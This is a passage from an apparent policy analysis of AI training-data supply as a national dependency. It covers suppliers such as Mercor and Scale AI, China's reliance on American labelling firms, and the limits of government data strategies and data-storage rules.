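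Only a few suppliers are well known. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) names Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake as Mercor's rivals. Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these suppliers are private and publish little about their revenue, so a reliable HHI is hard to calculate.

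Meta's experience suggests that a large buyer can lose a data supplier and carry on. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed by July. But it had an unusually good alternative in Scale AI, having bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion in 2025. The attack also showed that a thief who breaks into a supplier shared by several rival developers may learn what all of them are working on. Huxiu's *AI数据公司融资升温* (2026) reports that Mercor lost four terabytes of data and faces a class action.

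New suppliers of training data can appear much faster than new chip plants. Huxiu reports that the Chinese company UniPat was less than a year old when it began negotiating an investment that would value it at $2.5 billion. A new supplier's work may be poor, though, and some Chinese developers have blacklisted suppliers whose data they found disorganised. Even well-known material can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using a popular set of programming tests after a check of 138 problems found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

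China offers the best example of expert-written data as a foreign dependency. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants more Chinese customers. If the US government stopped these sales, the developers would have to turn to Chinese suppliers, whose business took off six to twelve months later than that of their American competitors. The delay would hurt the developers, but China has plenty of lawyers, doctors and engineers whom the Chinese suppliers could hire.

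### Why governments write so much about datasets

National or specialised datasets and rules on where data may be stored are two of the four inputs that AI policies mention most often. Data are a convenient subject for a strategy because governments already hold tax, health and land records, and their privacy regulators and data laws predate their AI strategies. Opening a dataset also costs far less than building a chip plant and doesn't require a foreign company's consent.

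Experts have also encouraged governments to pay attention to data. The Bennett Institute and OECD's *The AI Value Chain* (2025) cites researchers who think better data may prove as important as investment in infrastructure. It also says that industrial policy for AI has tended to emphasise hardware. Attention to data and an emphasis on hardware can coexist if governments write about data but spend their money on chips.

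Governments have reason to act early on training data, because waiting could do permanent damage and acting early is fairly cheap. A country that fails to keep its hospital scans this year can't buy them later, and when the last fluent speakers of a language die, no supplier can replace them. Foreign developers have little commercial reason to collect either kind of data. Only the state can open its own records, change copyright law or ask an ally for military recordings.

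The case against treating training data as a dependency is that most of these datasets are assets. Britain doesn't rely on an outside supplier for its own health records, so no foreign government can cut off access to them. Web text and expert-written examples do come from outside, but buyers can store the text and commission the examples. Well-organised data also can't make up for losing access to advanced packaging.

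Both arguments are sound because they concern different kinds of data. Military recordings from an ally come closest to meeting the working test, and rare-disease records from abroad may meet it in a few cases. State archives and small-language collections deserve attention and funding because a country could waste them, but that is not a reason to rank them with chips.

Rules on where data is stored deserve the least attention as a way to secure supply. They can protect privacy and keep records within reach of a country's courts. But data stored in the EU can still depend on an American company's service, as in the Lyon hospital example.
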